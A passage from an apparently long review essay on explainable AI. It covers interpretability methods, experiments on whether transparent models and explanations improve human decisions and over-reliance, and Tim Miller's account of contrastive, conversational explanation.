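Other researchers doubt that special training is necessary. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues trace circuits through the neurons of ordinary language models. They report that these neurons give as sparse a description as the features of sparse autoencoders, which researchers had adopted because they thought neurons were unreadable. Analyzing ordinary models has the advantage of working on models that people already use, but it can misrepresent the mechanism. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* examines a popular tool that replaces parts of a network with more readable substitutes. In a toy model with a known mechanism, the tool represented a chain of several steps as a sum of direct effects. Its output was right, but an engineer who trusted the explanation would not know that disabling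 an intermediate step could change the model's output.

The remaining option is to make only selected parts of a large model transparent. Suzuki and Wang recommend explaining the parts that matter for an application, and advise regulators to assume that explanations will always be incomplete. Gao and colleagues suggest training a sparse model, with bridges to a large dense one, on a narrow but important set of behaviours, such as deception or refusing a request. This seems the most realistic use of sparse training, because it avoids the cost of a complete sparse model and the length of a complete explanation. But it depends on the bridges, which the researchers have tested on tasks involving a quotation mark and a colon. Each task has one right continuation and one wrong one, which makes it easy to measure whether a circuit performs it. For deception, someone would first have to decide what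 the circuit should predict.

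## Do people decide better with a transparent model?

The case for readable models rests partly on the assumption that people who can read a model will rely on it when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested this assumption in four preregistered experiments with a total of 3,800 people.

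### Estimating apartment prices

The researchers recruited participants online to estimate the selling prices of apartments on New York's Upper West Side with the help of a linear model. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment, such as its floor area, maintenance fee and distance from the subway. Participants saw either the model's formula or a black box, and the model used either two features, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, or all eight. The two-feature and eight-feature models were almost equally accurate, and their rounded predictions were identical for all but one of the apartments. The first experiment had 1,250 participants, with about 250 in each of these four groups and another 250 who had no model.

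Participants practised on ten apartments and learned the true price each time. They then saw twelve new ones. For each, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its actual prediction and gave their own estimate of the price. Write *m* for the model's prediction, *g* for the participant's guess at it and *u* for her own estimate. The researchers calculated

simulation error = |*m* − *g*| and deviation = |*m* − *u*|.

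If a participant guesses that the model will predict $1 million, the model predicts $1.2 million, and she then estimates the price at $1.1 million, her simulation error is $200,000 and her deviation is $100,000.

A small deviation is desirable on ordinary apartments, because the model predicts their prices better than people do. But the model badly overprices the last two apartments, which have one bedroom and two or three bathrooms, because its formula adds $350,000 for every bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms. A large deviation on these two shows that the participant has noticed the mistake.

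People who saw the formula with two features predicted the model's output much better than the others. Those who saw the formula with eight features did worst, behind even the people who saw no formula. Eight is only slightly more than the seven or so items that Rudin takes as a guide to what people can handle.

On the ordinary apartments, people followed the visible two-feature model no more closely than the hidden eight-feature one. The experiment had an 80 per cent chance of detecting a $50,000 difference in deviation from the model's predictions, so it may have missed a smaller effect. Every version of the model improved people's estimates, but they would have done better still by copying its predictions.

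People who could see the model's formula had more trouble noticing its worst mistake. For the apartment with three bathrooms, they stayed closer to the inflated prediction than people who could not see the formula. For the apartment with two bathrooms, how far people deviated from the prediction did not differ significantly between the groups, but those who saw a formula made larger errors in estimating the true price. People with no model did better on this apartment than people with any version of the model.

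One test that Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed is to ask people to predict a model's output. People did this best with the visible two-feature model, by a wide margin, but the model didn't improve their decisions, so the test would have been a misleading proxy for decision quality here.

### Why people missed the mistake

New York's prices might have confused people from elsewhere, so Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues repeated the experiment with 750 new participants and divided the prices by ten. The results were much the same. In a third experiment, 1,000 people estimated all twelve prices before they learned that there was a model, then revised their estimates after seeing its predictions. This allowed the researchers to calculate the weight of advice,

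|*u*₂ − *u*₁| / |*m* − *u*₁|,

where *u*₁ is the first estimate and *u*₂ the revised one. Someone who moves from $900,000 to $1.1 million when the model predicts $1.3 million has a weight of 0.5. The average weight did not differ significantly between the visible two-feature model and the hidden eight-feature one, or between a hidden model and the same predictions under the label "Human Expert". This time, however, a visible formula did not make people worse at correcting the mistakes.

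The researchers considered two possible reasons for the change. One was that in the earlier experiments, people gave their final estimate with their guess at the model's prediction still on the screen. Those who could read the formula had accurately guessed the model's prediction, which was too high, while those with a black box had guessed lower because they assumed the model would allow for the odd layout. The other was information overload, in which the numbers in the formula distract people from the apartment.

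The last experiment, with 800 people, removed the guessing step and used only the two-feature model. Half the participants saw a warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Without the warning, people who could see the formula again stayed closer to the inflated predictions. With the warning, seeing the formula made no significant difference.

This fits the overload explanation and shows that the guessing step cannot be the whole cause. But the warning only shows that people do better once someone has pointed out the odd layout. They may have overlooked it because the formula took up their attention, or because the correct arithmetic made the price look justified. For the smaller of the two unusual apartments, the remaining difference had a p-value of 0.10, so the warning may not have removed all the harm.

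The researchers found the flaw by reading the formula. They saw that it added a large sum for each bathroom and designed an apartment to exploit this. Auditing a model at leisure is a different task from pricing one apartment after another. Most of Rudin's examples of the benefits of transparency, such as the errors her team found in the electrical grid data, resemble an audit. The experiments also tested laypeople with a single linear model. A credit officer who had used the same points table for years might already know its weaknesses.

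### Right and wrong advice

Similar doubts apply to explanations added to a black box. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed that earlier experiments favouring explanations had used models far more accurate than the participants. In one, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 51.1 per cent of the time on their own and 74.6 per cent with the model and its explanations, while the model alone was right 87.0 per cent of the time.

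That large improvement is not evidence that anyone understood the explanations. Suppose a person accepts the model's answer for a random 65 per cent of the reviews and relies on her own judgement for the rest. Her expected accuracy is 0.65 × 87.0 + 0.35 × 51.1, or about 74 per cent. When a model is much more accurate than the people using it, anything that persuades them to accept its answers more often will raise their accuracy, and they would do best to accept every answer.

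Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which people and the model were about equally good. They recruited 1,626 people to judge whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or to answer questions from the American law school admission test. About 100 people completed each version of each task. Everyone who had help from the model saw its recommendation and its confidence, and some also saw an explanation. For the reviews, the explanation highlighted words that supported either the recommended answer alone or both possible answers.

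On beer reviews, people alone were right 82 per cent of the time and the model 84 per cent. Together they reached 89 per cent when people saw only the model's confidence, and 88 per cent when they also saw the words supporting its answer. The difference was not significant, and explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on the other tasks either. Expert-written explanations did no better than those from LIME.

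The totals conceal two opposite effects. Explanations tended to make people more accurate when the model was right and less accurate when it was wrong. If they add *g* percentage points in the first case and subtract *l* in the second, the overall change with a model that is right 84 per cent of the time is

0.84*g* − 0.16*l*.

A gain of one point where the model is right therefore cancels a loss of just over five points where it is wrong.

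Over-reliance means accepting a model's output when it is wrong. In *Explainable AI Enhances Glaucoma Referrals* (2024), participants decided whether to refer patients, with advice from models that were right 80 per cent of the time. They agreed with 77 per cent of the wrong advice when it came without an explanation, and with 92 per cent when it came with scores for the importance of each feature. Overall accuracy hardly changed, at 58 and 60 per cent, so measuring accuracy alone would not have revealed the increase in over-reliance.

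The book reviews were an exception in Bansal and colleagues' study. Highlighting the words behind the model's recommendation made people about five percentage points more accurate when the model was wrong. Most people could judge those reviews correctly without help, so they may have seen the model fail and learned to ignore it.

### Data scientists and their tools

In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) observed 11 data scientists at a large technology company as they examined a model that predicted whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. Six had a transparent additive model with its curves, and five had SHAP charts for a LightGBM model. The researchers had prepared six problems that data scientists often meet. For example, they imitated a crude repair of missing data by changing the age of a tenth of the high earners to 38, which made predicted income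 rise sharply at that age.

On average, participants found 2.5 of the six problems. Only four noticed anything wrong with the age of 38, and only one noticed that three of the job categories were different names for federal employment. Yet they rated their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7. One participant using the transparent model said of the age of 38, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense."

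Kaur and colleagues surveyed 197 data scientists and gave about half of them charts with labels rearranged so that the least important features appeared to be the most important. These participants had less confidence in the model but were not significantly less willing to deploy it, and few voiced suspicion. Across the whole survey, about two-thirds rated the model as ready for use. Many relied on their experience of similar accuracy figures or invented a story that made the charts plausible. More experienced data scientists were less likely to accept the nonsensical charts.

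The survey gives some support to transparent models. People read the additive model's charts more accurately than the SHAP charts, with less mental effort, and were more sceptical when the researchers had tampered with the charts. But the two tools also had different chart designs, so these results may not be due to the model.

### Evidence from many experiments

The largest synthesis is a meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, which covers 106 experiments from January 2020 to June 2023. It measures differences by Hedges' *g*, roughly the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation. People with AI performed better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than people alone or AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23). Whether the AI explained its output made no significant difference.

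The relative skill of the person and the AI mattered much more. When people were better than the AI, the two together did better than either alone (*g* = 0.46). When the AI was better, adding a person made the results worse (*g* = −0.54). The figures below come from Vaccaro and colleagues and from Bansal and colleagues, who each compare several experiments.

| Task | Person alone | Model alone | Person with model |
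|---|---|---|---|
| Fake hotel reviews, with explanations | 51.1% | 87.0% | 74.6% |
| Fake hotel reviews, another experiment | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Income category, with explanations | 65% | 75% | 73% |
| Beer reviews, confidence only | 82% | 84% | 89% |
| Beer reviews, with explanations | 82% | 84% | 88% |
| Photographs of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the model. If so, explanations are hardest to make useful for the people who most need help. Explanations had no effect on average, but results varied enormously between experiments, so they may still help in some cases. An older meta-analysis of 44 studies, which *Explain To Decide* (2023) summarises, also found no significant difference between AI output with and without explanations.

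*Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) re-examines the 74 papers behind Vaccaro and colleagues' analysis and records whether participants were told the correct answer after each case. Only ten papers included this feedback. With explanations but no feedback, people and AI together did clearly worse than the better of the two alone (*g* = −0.31). With both explanations and feedback, they tended to do better (*g* = 0.30), although the margin of error includes zero.

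Feedback may let people discover when an explanation signals a mistake. However, none of the studies compared groups with and without feedback, and those that gave it may differ in other ways. The measure also compares a person and model working together with each working alone, not with the same combination without explanations. Bansal and colleagues gave feedback after every case, and their participants beat both the model and unaided people whether or not they saw explanations. Berger and colleagues accept that their evidence is correlational and ask for experiments that vary the feedback.

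Two studies from 2026 add to the doubts about explained advice. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) examined 16 experimental conditions in which 1,423 people received such advice. In 11 of them, a procedure that combined independent judgements from people and AI was more accurate. Explanations did not improve dermatologists' accuracy over plain advice, while the combining procedure raised it by three percentage points. The procedure did worse in some tests on fake hotel reviews, where people were barely better than chance and so had little to contribute.

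The other study, *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), tested explanations from language models. Of the 80 people who saw only the AI's prediction, 24 were more accurate than the AI. The proportion was similar with neutral explanations and lower with explanations designed to persuade. This analysis was exploratory, but it agrees with the earlier evidence on acceptance. A fluent argument for the AI's answer can make a wrong answer more convincing without giving people a way to tell that it is wrong.

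### When explanations help

Explanations can improve a decision only if they add something the person lacks. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) re-analysed two earlier experiments on this basis. Explanations reliably helped people detect deceptive texts, but made little difference when people judged whether a text was positive or negative. People can already judge a text's tone by reading it, so highlighted words gave them little new information. Some of the benefit for deceptive texts may come from people accepting the model's answers more often, as the model is much better than they are at that task.

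Explanations are also more useful when people can check an answer more easily than they can work it out themselves. *2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology* (2024) cites a survey by Fok and Weld, who found that explanations mostly failed to make people and AI better together than either alone, except when they helped people verify the answer. If the bank's model lists three late payments as a reason for refusing the loan applicant, a credit officer can look them up and may discover that one is a clerical error. A score of minus 14 for late payments would give her no quick way to tell whether the refusal is right. In Bansal and colleagues' study, only about 5 per cent of participants described using explanations to check the model's reasoning, falling to 2 per cent for the law school questions, where checking takes more work.

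Explanations can also address the mistake a person is likely to make. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) predicted which answer each person would probably give and explained why the AI's answer was better. This improved people's own decision-making skills more than explaining the AI's answer alone, without reducing their accuracy when they used the AI. People still relied on the AI too much.

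Other remedies change when people see the advice. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest asking people for their own estimate first, warning them about unusual cases and hiding the formula until they ask for it. Their third experiment is consistent with the first suggestion but did not isolate its effect. Asking for an estimate first also takes time, because people make every decision twice. A more radical proposal, evaluative AI, would present evidence without recommending an answer.

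### Trust, satisfaction and sound tests

Many studies ask people whether they trust a system or like its explanations. *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2020) reports that early experiments concentrated on such opinions and on whether people found the explanations interpretable, and that work on decisions was limited. Among practitioners surveyed by Moshkovitz and colleagues, 58.8 per cent said their explanations were meant to increase trust, but only 11.8 per cent had run a study with users.

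Stated trust is a poor measure because what people say often doesn't match what they do. In the first apartment experiment, people rated their confidence in the visible two-feature model a quarter of a point higher on a five-point scale than their confidence in the hidden eight-feature one, yet they followed both equally closely. Satisfaction is also a poor measure. On beer reviews, 70 per cent of Bansal and colleagues' participants called the AI's help useful when it came with expert-written explanations, compared with 57 per cent when they saw only its confidence, but the explanations did not make them significantly more accurate. When a change in trust does affect behaviour, it is an improvement only if trust rises for correct outputs and falls for wrong ones.

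A sound test therefore has to measure decisions on the task people will use the explanation for. It needs results for the person alone to show whether the model helped. It also needs results for the model alone, because people who simply follow the model can appear to understand it. Finally, it needs a group that receives the same advice without an explanation, to isolate the explanation's effect.

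Researchers must include enough cases in which the model is wrong, and report the results for those cases separately. If a model is right 98 per cent of the time, 100 typical cases contain about two mistakes, too few to reveal over-reliance. Adding more mistakes makes over-reliance easier to detect, but it also makes the model look less reliable than it is, and people who see it fail may stop trusting it. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues put their unusual apartments last for this reason. Researchers can also measure accuracy on right and wrong outputs separately, then weight the two results by how often each kind of output occurs in practice, as in the formula for *g* and *l*. They may have to give the mistakes extra weight if these are especially harmful.

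The bank could run such a test with its credit officers on old applications, but only those it approved, because it doesn't know whether the people it refused would have repaid. For the same reason, its officers never get feedback on wrongful refusals. To measure whether explanations help them catch such mistakes, the bank would have to lend to a random sample of applicants the model rejects and wait to see who repays.

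## Miller's account of explanation as a social act

A credit officer who explains a refusal face to face mentions only one or two entries from the file, chosen according to what the customer expected and already knows. In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, Tim Miller of the University of Melbourne argues that machines should explain their decisions in a similar way. His review, which he first posted in 2017 and published in 2019, surveys more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science. He complained that most researchers in explainable AI relied on their own intuitions about what makes a good explanation, although the people who understand a model best are badly placed to judge what will help a layperson.

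Miller draws four main findings from this literature. People ask why one thing happened rather than another, and they expect to hear only a few of the causes. They find causes more satisfying than probabilities. They also explain things in conversation, taking into account what the listener already believes. His running example is an imaginary program that sorts photographs of arthropods by five features.

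| Label | Legs | Stinger | Eyes | Compound eyes | Wings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spider | 8 | no | 8 | no | 0 |
| Beetle | 6 | no | 2 | yes | 2 |
| Bee | 6 | yes | 5 | yes | 4 |
| Fly | 6 | no | 5 | yes | 2 |

Suppose the program labels a photograph as a bee, and its user wants to know why. A complete causal account would include more than anyone wants to hear. It would cite all five features and explain how the program found and counted the legs, how it learned in training which counts go with which label, what hardware ran the calculation and why somebody built the program.

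### Why a bee rather than a fly

The philosopher Peter Lipton (not the Lipton who wrote *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*) called the event that happened the fact and the event the questioner had expected the foil. According to his Difference Condition, an answer to "why P rather than Q?" must name a cause of P that has no counterpart among the events that led to Q not happening. The answer therefore leaves out whatever the two cases share. If the woman expected a fly, it should cite only the stinger and the number of wings, because the legs and eyes are the same as a fly's. If she expected a beetle, three features differ, and if she expected a spider, all five do. Lipton thought that a sensible contrastive question needs a fact and a foil with largely similar histories, so that the differences stand out.

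In *Contrastive Explanation*, a follow-up paper, Miller (2018) retells the philosopher Alan Garfinkel's story about the bank robber Willie Sutton. A journalist asked Sutton why he robbed banks, and he supposedly replied that banks were where the money was. His answer explains why he robbed banks rather than other places, but not why he was a robber, which is presumably what the journalist wanted to know.

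Dennis Temple, another philosopher, objected that "why P rather than Q?" just means "why P and not Q?", so contrast adds nothing. Lipton replied that the second question takes more to answer. To explain why a barn burned and did not stay standing, one would have to give every cause of the fire, including the oxygen in the air, and explain why barns don't usually burn. The contrastive question has a much shorter answer. The number of wings in the photograph is enough to explain why it shows a bee rather than a fly.

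People often leave the foil out, which makes their questions hard for a machine to interpret. "Why did Elizabeth open the door?" could mean why she opened it rather than leaving it shut, opening the window, or letting Michael do it. "Because she was hot" is a good answer if the foil is leaving the door shut, but a poor one if the foil is turning on the air conditioning, since being hot would explain that too. Miller suggests asking for the foil where possible and otherwise assuming the normal case. A program that diagnoses glaucoma, for example, could compare the patient with a typical person who doesn't have it.

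Miller regards contrast as perhaps the most important point in the philosophical literature, but he also reports a disagreement from Van Bouwel and Weber. They accept that people ask contrastive questions when something surprises them, but argue that people who are merely curious may want the whole causal story. An auditor looking for flaws in a model is more like the curious person. She doesn't yet know what to be surprised by, so an explanation that addresses only one foil could easily leave out the flaw.

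### A few causes out of many

Contrast alone doesn't always make an explanation short. In Miller's sample dialogue, someone asks why the program labelled an image as a spider instead of a beetle. The two differ in four features, but the program mentions only the legs. The psychologist Denis Hilton drew the causal chain behind a few-paragraph story about a fatal car accident, and it had over 20 events and 30 causes. People who explain such an accident mention only one or two of them.

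The story came from an experiment by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. A teenager under the influence of drugs drives a truck into the car of a Mr Jones and kills him. In one version, Mr Jones had taken an unusual route home to enjoy the view, and in the other he had left work early. When readers completed a sentence beginning "if only", they tended to undo the unusual detail in their version. When the researchers asked them to imagine being the teenager's family, they more often undid something the teenager had done. The cause people single out therefore depends on what is abnormal and whose perspective they take.

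Abnormality also explains why people blame the explosion of the space shuttle Challenger on faulty seals and not on oxygen, which is present at every launch. People also favour explanations that involve intention. If ice caused an accident, they rate the explanation more highly when somebody deliberately sprayed water on the road than when the water came from a storm. They also prefer explanations with fewer causes. In another experiment, participants preferred to explain a patient's weight gain, fatigue and nausea by pregnancy rather than by three separate causes.

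The program cannot use abnormality to choose which feature to mention for the photograph, because in Miller's table both the stinger and the four wings are unique to bees. To choose well, it needs information about the person who asked.

### Causes and probabilities

Part of Miller's third finding, titled "Probabilities probably don't matter", is that people don't always prefer the most likely explanation. Tania Lombrozo repeated the experiment on symptoms, this time telling participants how common each disease was. Many still chose the single cause, and switched to the combination of causes only when it was much more likely.

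The other claim is that people do not find statistics satisfying as explanations. A student who asks why she got 50 per cent in an exam learns little from hearing that most students did. She would learn more from hearing why most of them scored so low, and more still from hearing what was wrong with her own answers. In the same way, if the woman heard that "95 per cent of photographs with this score show bees", she would know how far to trust the label but not what in the photograph had led to it.

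This second claim needs a qualification for models that learn from data. Miller borrows an example about a bag that contains only red balls. The bag's contents explain why somebody drew a red ball, but not why that ball is red. Training data can explain a model's output in the same way. When the person in Miller's dialogue asks how the program knows that spiders have eight legs, it answers that almost all the eight-legged animals in its training set had the label "spider". That statistic is also the cause of what the program learned. Similarly, a refused loan applicant may need to hear that the bank's past data contained very few people like her, and a rule against quoting frequencies would exclude that cause from the explanation.

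### Explanation as conversation

Hilton argued that explaining has two stages. In the first, the explainer works out the causes of an event. In the second, she presents some of them to another person in order to close a gap in that person's knowledge, and there she has to follow the rules of conversation. The philosopher Paul Grice had grouped these under four headings:

- quality: say only what you believe and have evidence for;
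- quantity: say as much as the purpose requires, and no more;
- relation: be relevant;
- manner: be clear, brief and orderly.

Slugoski and colleagues tested whether people explain this way. Participants read a police report about George, who was charged with assault after a school fight, and then explained the assault to a partner who was secretly one of the researchers. Some participants believed the partner already knew about George's character, and others believed the partner knew about the circumstances of the fight. Both groups tended to mention what they thought the partner didn't know.

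Giving too much information breaks the rule of quantity and can do harm. Tetlock and Boettger asked people to predict the grades of a student called David, who studied either 3 or 31 hours a week. When the description also contained irrelevant facts, the predictions became less extreme in both cases. The effect disappeared once the researchers said they had chosen the facts at random, so people seem to have assumed that the facts were included for a reason. Miller infers that a machine risks diluting the important part of an explanation when it displays a long causal chain. A chart with a score for every feature carries the same risk. People who saw a pricing formula missed its worst mistakes, and information overload was one suspected reason.

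The woman expected a fly, so the program can leave the legs and the eyes out of its explanation of the bee. If she says that she counted two wings, the stinger doesn't address her mistake, even though it is a genuine cause. A good explainer would say, "It has four wings, not two; the hind pair is partly hidden behind the front pair." The second half of the sentence supports the first, which she might otherwise dispute. Antaki and Leudar, who studied explanations in real conversations, found that most statements in them back up a claim in this way.

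### A formal definition of "rather than"

*Contrastive Explanation* turns Lipton's condition into a definition that a program could apply. Like Karimi's proposal for a ground truth, it starts from a structural causal model. In the insect example, the variables are the five features and the output. The paper uses Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl's definition of a cause. Roughly, *X* = *x* is an actual cause of an event if both are true, if giving *X* another value while holding some other variables at their actual values would have prevented the event, and if no smaller part of *X* would have been enough. Each of the five features is by itself an actual cause of the label "bee", because changing any one of them gives a combination that is not in the bee's row.

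A contrastive question has a fact φ and a foil ψ, so Miller defines its cause as a pair, ⟨*X* = *x*, *X* = *y*⟩, that meets five conditions:

1. *X* = *x* is at least part of an actual cause of φ.
2. The foil ψ is not true.
3. In some hypothetical situation that the model allows, *X* = *y* is at least part of an actual cause of ψ.
4. The values in *x* and *y* are all different.
5. *X* is as large as possible, so no bigger set of variables meets the other conditions.

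The fourth condition, which is Lipton's, excludes six legs, five eyes and compound eyes as answers to "why a bee rather than a fly?" This leaves two pairs, ⟨stinger, no stinger⟩ and ⟨four wings, two wings⟩. A theorem in the paper shows that giving all the contrasting features their foil values makes the foil true. Here, removing the stinger and two of the wings produces the fly's row in the table.

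Changing only one of the two features does not produce the label "fly". An insect with a stinger and two wings matches no row, so the program would output "unknown". The sentence about the wings therefore answers the woman's question correctly, but it isn't a counterfactual explanation. It is enough for her because she only wanted to understand the label. A loan applicant who wants to change the decision needs the complete set of differences. Logicians also use the name "contrastive explanation" for the smallest sets of changes that change the label, whatever the new label is. For this photograph, each of the five features forms such a set, since altering any one of them loses the label "bee".

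The paper also covers questions about two events that both happened, such as "why this result now, but that one last time?" A later version of *Contrastive Explanation* calls these questions bi-factual and says that explainable AI has neglected them. It cites a study of doctors in intensive care, some of whom wanted to see past patients with similar symptoms but not necessarily the same diagnosis. The loan applicant might ask why the bank refused her but lent to her brother, whose file is identical except that he has one late payment and she has three. Under the points table he scores −2, above the −4 he needs. The difference in late payments fully explains the two decisions, and finding it doesn't require imagining a hypothetical applicant.

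The theory also accounts for what the listener knows. *Modifications of the Miller definition of contrastive (counterfactual) explanations* (2023) restates how Miller moves from a cause to an explanation, representing the listener's knowledge as a set *K* of situations that she considers possible. The fact is true and the foil false in all of them, because she has seen the label. The cited cause must be true in some and false in others, so that she does not already know it. This requirement expresses Grice's rule of quantity in logical form, but it fits the insect example badly. Someone who knew the table could infer from the label alone that the insect has four wings, so citing the wings would tell her nothing new. Halpern and Pearl also allow explanations that describe the model itself, which is what most people asking about an AI system need.

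Miller says nobody can prove such a definition correct, and shows only that it is consistent and gives sensible results on examples. The definition also assumes that the explainer knows the causal model.

### A protocol taken from real conversations

These definitions cover a single answer, but people often reply to an explanation with another question or a challenge. In *A Grounded Interaction Protocol for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Madumal, Miller and colleagues (2019) sought to identify the usual order of these exchanges. They collected 398 explanation dialogues from 20 transcripts of journalists' interviews, chatbot conversations, question sessions on Reddit and hearings of the US Supreme Court. They labelled each passage by hand as, for example, a "why" question, an explanation, an acknowledgement or a counterargument. They then used the labels to build a state diagram, with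 arrows showing the moves that can follow each state.

A dialogue begins with a question, an explanation or an argument. After a question, the explainer can either explain or ask what the question means. After an explanation, the explainee can accept it, ask for more or dispute it. Disputing it starts a separate argument, in which the explainer can concede, object or explain further. The two can then return to the explanation. The dialogue ends when somebody raises a new topic. Earlier models of explanatory dialogue were largely conceptual, and Madumal and colleagues say that the one they compared with theirs could not handle more than one round of explanation.

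They tested the protocol with 14 people, who played the board game Ticket to Ride on a computer. Each player competed against an opponent to build railway routes across North America, with help from a program that predicted the opponent's plans from his moves and eye movements. A researcher in another room followed the protocol and used a simple template to put the program's predictions into words, but the players thought that they were chatting with the program itself.

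In one exchange, the program opens with an explanation: the opponent is looking at the route from Duluth to Omaha and will try to extend it to Kansas City. The player asks whether the opponent is going to Pittsburgh. The program explains further that he will try to build from Pittsburgh through Atlanta to Houston, because he has looked at that path repeatedly. The player challenges this explanation, saying that the opponent is going to El Paso, which opens an argument. The program concedes that the opponent is now looking at El Paso and predicts a route there from Little Rock through Dallas. The concession ends both the argument and the dialogue.

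The 14 players produced 101 dialogues, of which 96 followed the protocol. In the other five, players combined moves that the protocol keeps separate, for example by asking a follow-up question and starting an argument before the program had answered. The fit is good, but the researcher kept to the protocol throughout, so only the players could break it. The test also measured only whether conversations took the expected form, so a program that gave in to every challenge, right or wrong, would fit the protocol perfectly.

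The protocol has no test of understanding either. Douglas Walton, a philosopher of argument, wanted explanations to end with an examination, in which the explainer checks that the explainee has understood. Madumal and colleagues found no such stage in their transcripts and accept the explainee's acknowledgement instead. This matches how people talk, but people who say they understand an explanation often don't, as Kaur and colleagues found when they observed data scientists.

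### Building the explanation together

In Miller's account, the explainer fits the explanation to the listener but remains its author. Rohlfing and colleagues made the stronger claim in 2021 that the two people construct the explanation together. *Investigating Co-Constructive Behavior of Large Language Models in Explanation Dialogues* (2025) applies this idea to language models that act as explainers. It describes two tasks the explainer must perform, monitoring (continually checking what the explainee has understood) and scaffolding (adjusting the amount of help to what she can manage at that point).

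The most distinctive part of the claim is that both sides also change what they are explaining. The woman might begin by asking why the photograph shows a bee. After hearing about the hidden wings, she might realise she wants to know whether the program can count wings in blurred photographs at all. Madumal and colleagues would record this as the end of one dialogue and the start of another, because the topic has changed. For Rohlfing and colleagues, finding the right question is part of explaining, and neither person could have written that question down in advance.

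This is plausible but difficult to test, because free conversations differ in so many ways at once. *Bridging the Dual Nature* (2026) tries a compromise. The researchers had 104 students who had never played the board game Quarto! learn it from trained explainers. In half an hour of training, the explainers learned to distinguish how the game is built from why its parts matter, but they improvised their words and gestures. According to the paper's subtitle, explanations that integrated the two kinds of information enhanced understanding. This finding concerns the content of the explanations. To test co-construction itself, an experiment would have to compare people who can redirect the explainer with people who receive the same information but cannot. It should also measure both what they can do afterwards and how much they think they understand, a distinction that the study of language models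 draws too.

### Should machines copy human habits?

Most of Miller's evidence shows how people explain things and which explanations they like. It doesn't show that such explanations help people judge a machine, and some of the research he reviews suggests they may not. When Williams and colleagues had people learn to sort items into categories, those who explained each example to themselves became better at sorting items that fitted the general pattern but worse at sorting the exceptions, which are what people checking a model most need to notice.

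Miller usually treats human biases as something to work with. He praises a preliminary system that decides whether two photographs show the same person and chooses its explanations to match a known bias in how people explain things. The system cites lasting features such as age when it judges that the people are different, and clothing or a backpack when it judges that they are the same. The aim is to make the explanations more acceptable, but nobody had evaluated the system when Miller wrote. If a match depended on hair colour, people would easily accept an explanation that cited the backpack, but it would mislead them about the basis for the match.

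Selection can mislead people even when every statement is true. Under the points table, the refused applicant would have got the loan with one fewer late payment or with credit use below 40 per cent. A bank that mentions only the late payments obeys Lipton's condition and most of Grice's rules, but leaves out the one entry she could change this month. People disagree about when such omissions are acceptable. In *Empathy in Explanation* (2025), participants played a doctor whose patient asks what caused his terminal disease. They split evenly between those who took the patient's possible regret into account and those who preferred to tell him everything.

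*A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (2025) proposes judging an explanation first by its usefulness as an act of communication, which depends on what the listener knows and which decisions she faces. The applicant has to decide whether to dispute an entry, change her finances or try another bank, so on this view the bank should mention her credit use. This principle is helpful, but it relies on the explainer to take the listener's decisions seriously, and the bank may have other priorities.

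Miller is least consistent on whether a good explanation has to be true. He calls truth a necessary condition, and Grice's rule of quality forbids saying what one believes to be false. But he also writes that if the goal is to create trust, persuading people that a decision is correct could sometimes matter more than giving them its true cause. He suggests that it may be better to offer a less likely but more convincing explanation "if we want them to act in some positive way". The designer then decides which actions are positive. This would permit explanations written to persuade, which can make a wrong answer more convincing. Miller notes that the strategy has a limit, because people trust a driver's account of a car accident less than a bystander's, and they may be just as sceptical of a machine that they suspect of trying to win their trust.

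He also reports an experiment by Kulesza and colleagues that measured the trade-off between truth and simplicity. Participants received song recommendations with explanations that varied in soundness (how correct they were) and completeness (how many of the causes they covered). Explanations that were both sound and complete gave people the most accurate picture of the system but took the most effort. Complete but partly incorrect explanations improved understanding more than correct but incomplete ones, but they reduced trust. Kulesza and colleagues advise designers to be sound, be complete and not overwhelm people, though Miller acknowledges that the last conflicts with the first two. The result is also hard to reconcile with his second finding, because participants liked the sound but incomplete explanations least and asked for more clarification when they got them.

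Miller's account is weakest on finding the causes of a model's decision, which has to happen before the conversation starts. He writes that this is in many cases the easiest part of the problem, and that the causes are known with certainty when a machine explains its own decision. This was reasonable for the expert systems of the 1980s, whose rules people had written, but not for neural networks, where feature scores can mislead and several mechanisms can fit equally well. Miller also recommends using a separate, simpler model just for explanations, which may only approximate the original. Rudin's objection to imitations of black boxes applies directly to this model. A conversation built on it could break Grice's rule of quality while following all the others, and the listener could not tell.

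A different objection comes from the German sociologist Niklas Luhmann's theory of communication. Miller describes explanation as a transfer of knowledge, but Luhmann denied that communication transfers anything from one mind to another. In his theory, one person selects some information and a way of uttering it, and the other interprets the utterance in her own way. Neither can see into the other's mind, so each has to judge by what the other says next. If Luhmann is right, an explainer can't be sure that the explainee ends up with the explanation it chose, and her saying "I see" is only weak evidence that she did.

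This suggests that saying the right sentence isn't enough to complete an explanation, and it gives monitoring a clear purpose. It also allows for Walton's examinations, which Miller recommends as a starting point for explanatory dialogue. The program could show the woman another photograph and ask her for the label. Her answer would show whether she can use what she has learned, though it wouldn't reveal what is in her mind.

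### A refused phone contract

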